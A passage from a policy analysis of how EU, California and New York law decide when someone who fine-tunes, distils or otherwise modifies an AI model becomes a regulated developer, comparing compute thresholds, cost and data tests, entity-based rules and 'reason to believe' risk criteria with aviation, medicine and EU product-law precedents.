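This is more justification than the European Commission gives for one third, but it has problems. The result depends on the measurement noise, and with half as much noise the same calculation would give about 7%. The Chinchilla law also describes models trained from scratch, whereas a modifier usually starts from a finished model and often uses specialised data. In addition, the full law includes a constant for the loss that no amount of training removes, and the exponent of 0.15 applies only to the rest. For a large model, 15% more compute would therefore reduce total loss by much less than 2%. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledge that a little compute can sometimes bring large gains, citing UL2R, a training method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to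 1% of the original compute.

They give three reasons for the rule. It treats equally capable models alike, however they were trained. Regulators could enforce it because few developers work at this scale. It also spares individuals and small organisations, because training a model with 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $100 million and 15% of that is about $15 million. This last reason depends on the 10^26 figure, since 15% of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold would cost closer to $1.5 million.

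One of their examples does not follow from the rule. They write that the rule would cover models developed with 1.5×10^25 FLOP, but adding 15% to that compute gives only about 1.7×10^25. They may have meant a fine-tuning run of 1.5×10^25 FLOP.

The executive order has been revoked (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*), but the 10^26 figure remains in state law, where a rule like this one could still be useful.

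### SB 1047 and the original developer's responsibility

California nearly enacted a separate threshold for modifiers in 2024. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer. Developers would have faced heavy duties, including a written safety protocol, the ability to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit.

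The bill kept the original developer responsible for smaller changes. It defined "covered model derivatives" to include unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and copies fine-tuned with less compute. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing critical harms, such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon. It also had to explain in its safety protocol how it tested for the risks of later modifications, which the bill explicitly defined to include removing safeguards. Someone who removed a model's refusals would not have become a developer under the bill, but the original developer would have had to plan for that change before release.

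The drafting was flawed because the $10 million condition also appears in the clause on derivatives fine-tuned with less compute. Read literally, the clause did not count a copy fine-tuned for $500 as a derivative, and such a copy was not a new covered model either. A court might have avoided this result because the developer's duty to test for modifications was worded more broadly.

At $100 million per 10^26 FLOP, a run of 3×10^25 costs about $30 million, so the $10 million test would not have affected who became a developer until compute prices fell by about two thirds.

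An earlier draft of SB 1047 used a relative test. Zvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* explains that modifiers would have had to compare their compute with a quarter of the original model's. That draft also required developers who made fine-tuning possible to give modifiers the information needed to work out whether they had passed the threshold. The EU rule has no such duty, so it needs fallback thresholds. A later version of the bill, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, replaced the quarter with the fixed 3×10^25 but still had no cost test.

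The fine-tuning clause of the final bill does not cover our example modifier, for two reasons. The modifier used half the required compute, and the base model, at 9×10^25, was not a covered model. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that fine-tuning a base model below 10^26 apparently would not have counted at all, however much of it the modifier did.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he questioned whether a model's cost and compute, rather than its actual risks, should determine who is regulated.

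### SB 53 and the cumulative total

A year later, Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Our modified model is a frontier model at 1.05×10^26 operations, although its base was not.

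The law requires every frontier developer to publish a short transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, must also publish and follow a full framework for managing catastrophic risks.

It is unclear whether the modifier in our example is a frontier developer. The definition requires that a person has trained a frontier model and that "the person has used" (or intends to use) enough computing power to meet the 10^26 specification. This wording can be read in two ways.

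On a narrow reading, only the modifier's own compute matters. Our modifier used 1.5×10^25 FLOP, far below the 10^26 threshold. The original developer used 9×10^25, which is also below it, so California would treat the model as a frontier model but neither party as a frontier developer. This reading would also exclude almost all outside modifiers, because few could use 10^26 FLOP on a change.

On a broad reading, the modifier's compute total includes the original training, just as the model's does. This reading covers our modifier, but it also covers anyone who makes a trivial change to a model already above 10^26 FLOP. If the original training took 2×10^26 FLOP, the total is over the threshold before the modifier begins. The hospital that trains on clinical notes and the individual who removes refusals would both become frontier developers if they started from such a model.

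The counting rule supports the broad reading, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the threshold as cumulative over initial training and later changes. The words "the person has used" and the legislature's stated aim of sparing smaller companies behind the frontier support the narrow reading. A court could adopt a middle reading, holding that a trivial change does not amount to "training" a frontier model. That would be sensible, but AGORA's text does not define a "material" modification, so modifiers would have to guess which changes count as trivial.

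The broad reading is less burdensome than it sounds. A small modifier's transparency report must include a website, a means of contact, the release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any restrictions. Many people who share models already publish most of this in a model card, a description released with the model. The law accepts a model card as the report.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition. It must consider whether people can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to them. One option would be to require both a total above 10^26 and a minimum contribution from the modifier, such as 15% of the original compute. This would cover our modifier and exclude the hospital and the individual.

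### New York's rule for distilled models

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a separate rule for distillation. The text published by the New York State Senate treated a distilled model as a frontier model if its parent's training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million, and the compute for the distilled model cost over $5 million. At the same prices as before, $5 million pays for about 5×10^24 operations, a twentieth of the 10^26 threshold.

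The rule was meant to account for the abilities that a distilled model inherits from its parent. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a different correction: regulators would allow for compute savings of up to about tenfold when a model learns from another. With a tenfold allowance, regulators would treat a distilled model trained with 10^25 FLOP like an ordinary one trained with 10^26. The size of the correction is uncertain. In one set of experiments they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, which implies a factor of only 2.5.

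New York's rule would have covered few modifiers anyway. Its duties applied only to a "large developer", which, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, meant one that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A start-up that distilled a frontier model for $6 million would have produced a frontier model but had no duties under the rule. The definition of distillation also required the new model to be smaller than its parent, with "similar or equivalent capabilities", so applying it would have required comparing the two models. Our example modifier is outside the distillation rule, and its roughly $15 million of compute is well below the spending requirement.

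The rule never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with lawmakers, and the legislature passed the amended version in March 2026. The amendment repealed and replaced the original article, as the New York State Senate page shows. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the new definition of a frontier model drops both the $100 million cost test and the distillation rule. The act now covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says that this threshold matches California's and that enforcement begins in January 2027. New York's act therefore doesn't cover small modifiers, regardless of how they change a model.

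Federal law could override both statutes. Shortly before Hochul signed the act, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). Two proposals in Congress go further. A June House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A September Senate draft would override state AI laws and create a federal duty of care (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither seems close to passing. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections, although the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

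### How the tests change with the base model

The compute tests diverge most when the size of the base model changes. The table shows how much compute a modifier must use before each test applies, assuming any cost conditions are met.

| Test | Base of 3×10^25 FLOP | Base of 9×10^25 | Base of 2×10^26 | Base of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: one third of the original | 10^25 | 3×10^25 | 6.7×10^25 | 3.3×10^26 |
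| 15% of the original and a total above 10^26 | 7×10^25 | 1.35×10^25 | 3×10^25 | 1.5×10^26 |
| SB 53, broad reading | 7×10^25 | 10^25 | Any amount | Any amount |
| SB 53, narrow reading | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| SB 1047's fine-tuning clause | Never applies | Never applies | 3×10^25 | 3×10^25 |

A relative threshold becomes more permissive as base models grow. A modifier could add 3×10^26 FLOP to a 10^27 FLOP model without reaching the EU threshold, although that is three times the compute that defines a frontier model in California. SB 1047's fixed threshold of 3×10^25 FLOP becomes stricter relative to the base model, falling from 15% of a 2×10^26 FLOP base to 3% of a 10^27 FLOP base. A cumulative total measures how much training the finished model has had, which helps predict its general capability but does not show how much the modifier contributed.

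None of the American tests covers any of the four example modifiers. The modifiers' base model took 3×10^25 FLOP, and even the language firm brings the total to only 4.2×10^25. The exclusion is deliberate, since these laws target catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. It also means that someone can remove the refusals from a fairly capable model without being covered by any of the tests.

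### Cost and data

Williams and colleagues list the strengths and weaknesses of other criteria in an appendix. One is a limit on the cost of a modification, either in money or as a share of the original developer's costs. Cost is easy to measure and can include expenses that a FLOP count ignores, such as buying data. SB 1047 used the average market price of cloud compute to calculate cost, so a company could not have lowered its figure by using its own chips or getting a discount.

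As compute gets cheaper, a fixed cost threshold allows more of it, while a fixed compute threshold covers more people because more can afford to reach it. SB 1047 combined the two partly for this reason. But a cost threshold misses cheap changes that weaken safeguards, such as the individual's run in our example, which would cost about a dollar.

Williams and colleagues suggest using the amount of training data as a criterion for modifiers who can't calculate their compute accurately. For ordinary fine-tuning, this adds little information because compute rises in proportion to tokens. But it is simpler, because a customer who fine-tunes through an API knows how many tokens it has uploaded, even if the developer keeps the model's size secret.

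The amount of data can be a poor guide to compute in reinforcement learning, where a model may make thousands of attempts at each problem. The security firm could use a great deal of compute on a small collection of problems and look like a minor modifier under a data threshold. A data threshold would also rank the hospital (100 million tokens) a hundred times above the individual (one million).

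The content of the data is a better indicator of risk. A law could cover anyone who fine-tunes a model on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. Williams and colleagues say such material is hard to separate from general biology. The hospital's notes would mention infections, poisonings and radiotherapy, so a loosely worded rule could cover the hospital too. A narrower rule could list particular kinds of data, such as protocols for making a pathogen more transmissible, but somebody would have to maintain the list. The narrower rule would also miss the individual if the training examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests but contained no dangerous information.

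### The kind of change and control of the weights

A law could instead apply to certain types of modification. The crudest version would cover all fine-tuning. It would regulate an enormous number of harmless changes but leave out added tools and scaffolding.

A better test would be whether the modifier has altered the model's safety features. Williams and colleagues consider this a relatively good proxy for some risks, and it is one of the few criteria in their appendix aimed directly at the individual in our example. They also rate the type of modification as relatively easy to measure. That is true when someone removes refusals on purpose and advertises the result, but much less so when the weakening is accidental, as in the hospital's case. A rule limited to deliberate removal would avoid that problem, but it would depend on intent, which is not simple to measure.

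Control of the weights is easy to establish, since a modifier either has a copy or doesn't. It is a poor guide to whether a change is dangerous, but it helps identify who can address the danger. A modifier with the weights can retrain the model or withhold it, while an API customer depends on the upstream developer. Williams and colleagues note that a rule based on control of the weights could seem unfair to open-source models. The rule would be most useful as a second condition, to decide whether the modifier or the upstream developer should fix a problem.

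Their appendix also includes a measure of how much more the modified model costs to run than the original, which responds to changes outside training. A modifier may greatly improve a model's performance without further training by making it reason at length before answering. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times the optimal amount of compute can usually substitute for about 100 times more training compute. Ansari finds that the existing thresholds do not count the compute used to run models. But inefficient software can also raise the running cost, and Williams and colleagues caution that researchers have not yet established clear scaling laws for this cost.

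### The size of the modifier and of the original model

Company size, measured by revenue, market value or staff, identifies those best able to afford compliance, but in our examples it could rank the modifiers in the reverse order of their risk. A large hospital group can have revenue above $500 million, while the individual has none. Size makes more sense for limiting who has to do expensive work, which is roughly how SB 53 uses it, than for finding dangerous changes.

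The compute used to train the original model is a better starting point, because the risk of a change depends partly on the base model. A regulator could use it to exclude most derivatives of small models at once. The number of parameters could serve the same purpose when the developer of an open model keeps its training compute secret. But neither measure distinguishes between changes to the same model. All four of our modifiers start from the same base, so each measure would cover all of them or none. Williams and colleagues therefore consider these criteria unsuitable on their own.

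Another possible criterion is whether the upstream developer can monitor and reduce the risks of modifications. Exempting modifiers who choose such a developer's model would reward caution by both modifiers and upstream developers, but it would again favour closed models over open ones. Criteria that require testing the modified model, such as a marked improvement in its capabilities, may track risk more closely, but they cost more to apply.

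### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, proposes making the company the main object of regulation. It argues that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. In 2024, for example, OpenAI released o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and a smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

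They cite estimates that post-training, the stage that includes this reinforcement learning, takes 10% to 20% of a model's total training compute. That equals 11% to 25% of the compute used before post-training. If an outside modifier did the same post-training on a base model, the added compute would be below the EU's one-third threshold and could be above or below 15%.

Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Lawmakers could vary the amount, count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a model threshold. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act are similar hybrids that combine a model's compute with a company's revenue.

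Unlike every other test in this section, this approach doesn't require deciding when a modified model becomes a new one. A covered company would report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying. This duty would apply whether the company called a change a new model, an update or a new system. If a large company adapted someone else's model, its duties would cover the result without anyone having to calculate a share of compute.

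Companies might try to split their spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier firms.

A more serious objection is that the law would miss dangerous models made by anyone else. The language firm's training run would cost about $12 million, little more than 1% of the proposed trigger, and the other three modifiers would spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that models well behind the frontier could one day help people build biological weapons, and write that "we do not have any very good answer" for regulating such models. They suggest that society would then need to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models might also become necessary, but they warn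 that these limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

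## General criteria: reason to believe that a change raises risk

A general criterion can cover an individual who removes a model's refusals, which none of the numerical tests does. In the main example, from Williams and colleagues, a modifier is in scope if it has "reason to believe" that its changes are "likely to increase risk to an unacceptable level".

### The case for a criterion based on risk

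The best argument for this criterion is that its wording matches the law's purpose. The individual uses about eight million times less compute than the EU threshold for the same model, but that doesn't matter if the test is whether the model has become more dangerous. The language firm is above the EU threshold, yet it could stay out of scope if it has only added a language. No compute threshold can produce both results, because any threshold low enough to include the individual would also include the language firm, the hospital and most others who fine-tune the model.

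A risk criterion also covers changes that involve little or no training. In one technique that Williams and colleagues describe, the model proposes several solutions to a problem and a second model rates them, so that the program can submit the best one. This can improve the results without changing the original weights. The criterion would also apply to techniques that have not been invented yet.

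General criteria should therefore need fewer updates, as Williams and colleagues expect. The European Commission and California's legislature both rewrote their numerical tests for modifiers before finalizing them.

Modifiers can also stay out of scope of a numerical test without making their models any safer, by stopping training just below the threshold or dividing the work between subsidiaries. Neither method would keep them out of scope of a risk criterion, since the finished model is just as dangerous.

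The modifier also tends to know things about the change that nobody else does. The individual knows what the million tokens were for, and the security firm knows which kinds of flaw its model has learned to find, but a regulator cannot learn either from a compute figure alone. A criterion based on the modifier's own reasons for concern uses this knowledge.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the drawback of a general criterion is uncertainty about who is in scope. The degree of uncertainty depends on how a legislature defines the criterion's terms, most of which can be read in more than one way.

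### What a modifier has to know

The formula refers to the modifier's own reasons for belief, but employees of the same company may know different things. The engineer who assembled the training data may know that it contains working attack code, while the manager who approves the release does not. Courts generally treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company. A statute could make this rule explicit, or make one named person responsible for judging whether a change raises risk.

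It is less clear how much the modifier must know. On the narrowest reading, the modifier must actually believe that the change raises risk, so someone who sincerely but unreasonably thinks it is safe is out of scope. American tort law offers two weaker standards. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the case law, someone has "reason to know" a fact if the information they already have would lead a reasonable person to infer it. Someone "should know" a fact if a careful person in their position would have found it out, so this standard, unlike the first, implies a duty to investigate.

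The choice matters most for the hospital. Suppose it has fine-tuned its model on clinical notes and never checked whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. It does not actually believe that risk has risen. Whether it has reason to believe so depends on what its engineers have read, since published experiments show that even harmless training data can weaken refusals. But the experiments show only that this is possible, not that it is likely in this case. Under a "should know" standard, the hospital would be in scope if refusals had collapsed and a careful hospital would have checked.

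"Reason to believe" sounds closest to "reason to know", which would mean modifiers have no duty to test. A European court wouldn't be bound by American usage, so a European law would need its own definition. The Commission's April 2025 draft used a standard close to "should know", but only for the original model's training compute, which is much easier to know than a level of risk.

The word "likely" can also mislead, because it describes the increase in risk rather than the harm. A modifier could think its model will almost certainly never help anyone build a weapon and still have reason to believe the risk is unacceptable, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of mass deaths may be too high. Elsewhere, Williams and colleagues use looser wording that covers modifications that "could have resulted in unacceptable risks". Almost any change to a very capable model could do that, so a criterion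 that used "could" instead of "likely" would cover far more modifiers.

### Which baseline, and whose limit

The formula combines an increase in risk with an absolute level. Suppose a regulator scored risk from 0 to 100 and treated anything above 50 as unacceptable. A change that took a model from 45 to 55 would be covered, while a change from 5 to 45 would not, although it added four times as much risk. If a model already scored 60, a modifier who took it to 90 could argue that the change did not raise risk "to" an unacceptable level because the risk was already unacceptable. A statute could prevent this argument by also covering anyone who makes an already unacceptable risk worse.

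The size of the increase also depends on the baseline, and the better baseline is the model as the upstream developer released it, with its safeguards working. The individual has increased the risk a great deal compared with that model, but only a little compared with what anyone could do with the same weights for a dollar, and even less if several uncensored copies of the model are already online. Comparisons with other people's copies help estimate how much harm one more upload will do. They are a poor test of whether the rules should cover an uploader, because each uploader could point to the others and nobody would be responsible.

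Somebody then has to decide how much of an increase in risk is unacceptable. If modifiers decide for themselves, the most reckless will allow themselves the most risk. Upstream developers know their models better than modifiers do, and Williams and colleagues would require them to determine, with guidance from the authorities, which modifications raise risk too much. But an upstream developer may compete with its modifiers, which gives it a motive to call their changes dangerous.

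The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the cybersecurity of software and connected devices. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers must judge the remaining risk against a regulatory standard and may not base that judgment on their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. The same principle would suit AI models, but regulators would have to write the standard first, because neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 specifies how probable a catastrophe must be for a model to be unacceptable.

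### Aircraft, medicines and medical devices

Regulators in other industries have long judged modifications by broad tests. They compare the changed product with a previously assessed original, and usually do not consider what the modifier believed.

Aviation is a close parallel because companies other than the manufacturer often make the changes. In the United States and the EU, an aircraft in commercial use needs a type certificate, which confirms that its design meets safety rules. A company that wants to add fuel-saving winglets to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate. According to Williams and colleagues, the company has to test the change and show that the whole aircraft remains safe. Minor changes, which do not appreciably affect things like weight, strength and reliability, get lighter treatment. A fundamental redesign may need a new type certificate. "Appreciably"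 is no more precise than "significant", but the company gets an answer from the aviation authority before anyone uses the modified aircraft.

Medicines regulators in the EU and the UK classify changes to a licensed medicine ("variations") as minor or major. A manufacturer only has to notify the regulator of a slight adjustment to its production process, but it needs approval for a change that could affect safety, quality or efficacy. These rules mostly cover companies that change their own products, so they are a better model for upstream developers than for modifiers. A company that makes a generic copy of another company's medicine needs its own approval and has to show that the copy is equivalent. Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers could similarly have to show that their model meets the same safety benchmarks as the original.

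When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medical AI device, it can also approve a "predetermined change control plan", under a power that Congress granted in 2022. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they bring. It can then make those changes without applying again. A maker that retrains a diagnostic tool every few months can therefore check whether the plan covers each update, instead of disputing each time whether the change is significant enough to need a new application. Only the device's maker can rely on the plan, so it would not cover a hospital that retrained the tool itself.

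### Substantial modification in EU law

Under EU product law, a "substantial modification" is a change that makes an existing product legally new. The Commission's Blue Guide has a three-part test for this, set out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies. The change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee. It must create a different hazard or raise the level of risk. And someone must supply the product or put it into use. CERRE adds that, as a rule of thumb, such a change also calls for new protective measures.

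The Blue Guide isn't binding, but the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, turns a similar definition into law. The need for new protective measures is the most practical part of the test, because an engineer can usually tell whether a faster cutting machine needs another guard, even if nobody can quantify the risk.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies the idea to software. Under Article 22, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 22 CRA*, a third party that substantially modifies a product and supplies it to others becomes its manufacturer. The modifier's duties cover only the part it changed, unless the change affects the cybersecurity of the whole product. Orrick adds that the modifier need not repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect. This limit would help few people who fine-tune AI models, though it is sensible for ordinary software, because it is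 hard to say which parts of a model's behavior fine-tuning has left unchanged. For example, fine-tuning a model on clinical notes can alter how it responds to requests about weapons.

The Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act listed signs of added risk for deciding whether a software update is substantial. CERRE reports that these included whether the update opens a new route of attack and whether it makes a known risk more likely or more damaging. The final guidance, published in July 2026, is not binding. It contains 67 practical examples on this and other topics, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, so a company with an unusual update can at least look for a similar case.

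### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act applies its own version of this test to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee it in that assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Under Article 25, a third party that makes such a change becomes the provider, and the system needs a new assessment. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which shows the text after the 2026 amendments, adds that someone who gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose also becomes a provider.

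The provider can partly decide in advance which changes will count as substantial modifications. Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that keep learning in use if the provider planned and documented them in the first assessment. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans. CERRE points out that the provider therefore has a strategic choice about how broadly to define the assessment. A broad assessment costs more at the start but leaves fewer later changes to dispute.

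One of the paper's examples shows how hard the test can be to apply. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer adds staff attendance records and video analysis and uses the system to decide on promotions, that is probably a substantial modification. But the retailer could also use the unchanged system for all its vacancies, retrain it on a new year of applications, or lower the score needed for the shortlist. It is unclear whether any of these would count as a substantial modification, though each could change who gets a job.

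*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a similar dispute over a hospital triage system. After a disease outbreak, the provider retrains the system every night for about a month, while the hospital's own engineers make changes through an API that the provider does not oversee. The provider insists that the system is the same and that its accuracy remains stable, but many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment. According to Ferrario, the conformity assessment makes it possible to settle such a dispute because it fixes what the system was for and what counted as working properly. On his analysis, the system has probably become a new one unless its documentation provided for the changes.

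A baseline for each product can still miss risks that arise from interactions between products. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and passes the scores to a second system that monitors the patients afterwards. The first provider retrains its system under a plan it declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the scores now mean something slightly different, and the second system may miss deteriorating patients even though nobody has changed it.

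Nobody yet knows how well the AI Act's test works, because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machines. Providers also lack most of the technical standards that would help them judge whether a change affects compliance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of these standards had been published, on quality management.

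### What a general-purpose model lacks

The table compares these tests with "reason to believe".

| Regime | Baseline | Question about the change | Who answers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified aircraft | Certified design | Does it appreciably affect safety-related characteristics? | Aviation authority, for major changes |
| Licensed medicines | Approved medicine | Could it affect safety, quality or efficacy? | Medicines regulator, for major changes |
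| Medical AI in the US | Authorised device and agreed plan | Does the plan cover it? | The device's maker |
| Machinery and software in the EU | Original risk assessment | Does it create a new hazard or raise the risk? | The modifier |
| High-risk AI systems | Conformity assessment | Was it unforeseen, and does it affect compliance or purpose? | The modifier |
| General-purpose models under "reason to believe" | No approved baseline | Is it likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level? | The modifier |

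The older regimes work because the original product has been assessed, its purpose is stated and, for the most dangerous products, an expert regulator rules on changes in advance. General-purpose models have no approved original, since neither the EU nor California requires a regulator to approve a model before release. Upstream developers assess their most capable models, but a modifier may never see the full results.

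The lack of a stated purpose is harder to fix. An aircraft has to fly safely and a medicine has to treat a particular condition, but a language model may write poems, debug software and answer questions about viruses. CERRE gives the example of a company that licenses a general assistant for all its staff, some of whom, in the personnel department, start using it to summarise and compare job applications. The assistant may now have a high-risk purpose, although nobody has modified it or decided to use it for recruitment. CERRE concludes that the substantial modification test does not carry over directly to general-purpose systems. The Commission's "significant change" test for modified models has the same weakness, which may be why the Commission relies on a compute figure in practice.

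The EU has a specialist regulator, the AI Office. But so many new derivatives appear every day that advance approval, as in aviation, is realistic for only a small fraction of them.

A safety case could replace part of the missing baseline. If the upstream developer published the conditions under which its safety argument holds, a modifier could check whether its change breaks them. This is easier than judging the broader question of whether risk has become unacceptable. Williams and colleagues suggest that a modifier could meet its duties by staying within those conditions. They also suggest that upstream developers include safety buffers for likely modifications and tell modifiers when they are about to exceed those buffers.

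### CERRE's recommendations

CERRE published its paper in June 2026 to influence guidelines that the AI Office is preparing on high-risk systems. It recommends keeping the broad test and making it easier to apply. The guidelines would describe general signs of a substantial change, such as a new function that adds risk or a marked shift in the system's bias or robustness. They would also list where changes occur (the model, the surrounding software, the safeguards and human oversight) and give examples of changes that do and do not count. Numerical thresholds could help where feasible, if they did not favour particular technologies. CERRE wants engineers, not only lawyers, to be able to use the guidelines.

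It also recommends that routine updates stay outside the test, so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. To stop many small updates from adding up to a large unassessed change, the AI Office could require a periodic review of their combined effect. Such a review would solve a problem that the EU's compute guidelines leave open when a modifier trains in several rounds.

For general-purpose systems, CERRE mostly identifies questions that the AI Office should answer, including when ordinary use by staff gives a system a high-risk purpose and who is responsible when an AI agent carries out a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it. The remaining recommendations are for clearer rules on testing and internal use, on what upstream and downstream companies must tell each other, and on terms that have different meanings in different EU laws.

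Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared. They would benefit from lenient treatment of routine updates, but the paper's reasons for it are sound. The proposal to give examples on both sides of the line is the most useful one for modifiers, and it would work for models as well as systems.

### The four modifiers under the criterion

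The results for our four modifiers depend on the standard of knowledge. The table assumes that the hospital and the language firm have not tested their models' refusals.

| Modifier | Actual belief | Reason to believe | Should have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hospital | Out | Probably out | Depends on what a test would have shown |
| B: language firm | Out | Probably out | Depends on refusals in the new language |
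| C: individual | In | In | In |
| D: security firm | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

The individual is the clearest case, because they changed the model in order to remove refusals. A regulator could prove this from the training data or from the word "uncensored" in the model's name. The only serious defence is that the original model is too weak for the risk to be unacceptable, which is not very convincing for a model that took 3×10^25 FLOP to train.

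The hospital and the language firm are probably out of scope because neither has a specific reason to suspect a problem. But if the language firm's users reported that the model gives bomb-making instructions in the new language, the firm would have reason to believe that the risk had risen. A law would have to specify whether information received after release brings a modifier into scope. Such information probably should count, since the firm can still correct the model or withdraw it from its own service.

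The security firm knows exactly what it has done, so the standard of knowledge makes no difference in its case. The dispute is instead about whether the risk is acceptable. The firm's own tests will show that the model finds far more software flaws than the original did, and attackers could use that ability. In the firm's favour, defenders can use the model to repair flaws first, and the firm may keep the weights private and sell access only to customers it has checked. The model could therefore be acceptable as a restricted service but not as a public download.

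The formula covers modifications that someone has already made, which makes it hard to plan ahead. At the prices used earlier, the security firm's training run costs about $1.5 million. The firm would want to know before spending that money whether the result will put it in scope, but it can't measure the new capability until after the training. With the compute threshold, it can at least find out in advance.

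### Modifiers who cannot tell

One objection to this criterion is that many modifiers know too little about the original model to judge whether their change raises risk. A customer who fine-tunes through an API can compare the model's answers before and after the change, but can't see what dangerous abilities the upstream developer found in its own tests or which filters the developer runs around the model. Someone with the weights can examine the model more closely, but may still lack the expertise to test it for knowledge of biological weapons.

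Modifiers also document little about their results. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) examined the model cards of 300 widely downloaded fine-tuned models. In a random sample with 198 readable cards, 73% reported some test result, but only three gave results from more than one training run. None of the 300 models had a card that reported how often training failed.

The same training setup can produce different models. Choi and colleagues repeatedly trained a model to detect false answers, changing only the random seed, the number that determines chance elements such as the order of the data. About one run in five fell below the required performance, and some did no better than guessing. A detector that fails this way may flag nothing, which looks the same as if there were no false answers to flag. The experiment measured performance, not safety, but if refusals vary similarly,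 a modifier who tested one version would know little about the next. Two people could then make what they thought was the same change and have good reasons for different beliefs about whether it raises risk.

The AI Act deals with part of this problem for high-risk systems. When a modifier becomes the new provider, Article 25(2) requires the original provider to supply the necessary information and reasonable technical access. CERRE notes that the original provider has no such duty if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A similar duty for upstream developers of general-purpose models would make a "reason to believe" test fairer, but with the same exception, developers could avoid the duty by adding a line to their terms of use.

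### Modifiers who prefer not to know

The criterion can also discourage testing. If the hospital tests its model and finds that refusals have weakened, it has reason to believe that risk has risen and may have to register, report or retrain, but if it never tests, it can truthfully say that it had no reason for concern. Testing also costs money, so the hospital might decide, on its lawyers' advice, not to test. The public would then be worse off than with no rule, because without one, testing would not create these legal duties.

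Courts have a partial answer in the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. This would cover a firm that cancelled a safety test because its engineers expected a bad result, but not a hospital that never thought of testing. The second case is probably much more common.

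A legislature could go further and impose a duty to inquire, by adopting a "should have known" standard or by requiring a test after every modification. This would remove the reward for ignorance, but it would also give every modifier a duty, when the criterion was meant to limit who has one. Testing each of the roughly 424,000 derivatives in Hugging Face's table for an hour would take about 210 person-years. An hour is not much to ask of one modifier, particularly if the test is a standard set of dangerous requests, but a full investigation of the model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks would be excessive for nearly all modifiers. The duty therefore has to vary with the power of the original model, so it needs its own scope test.

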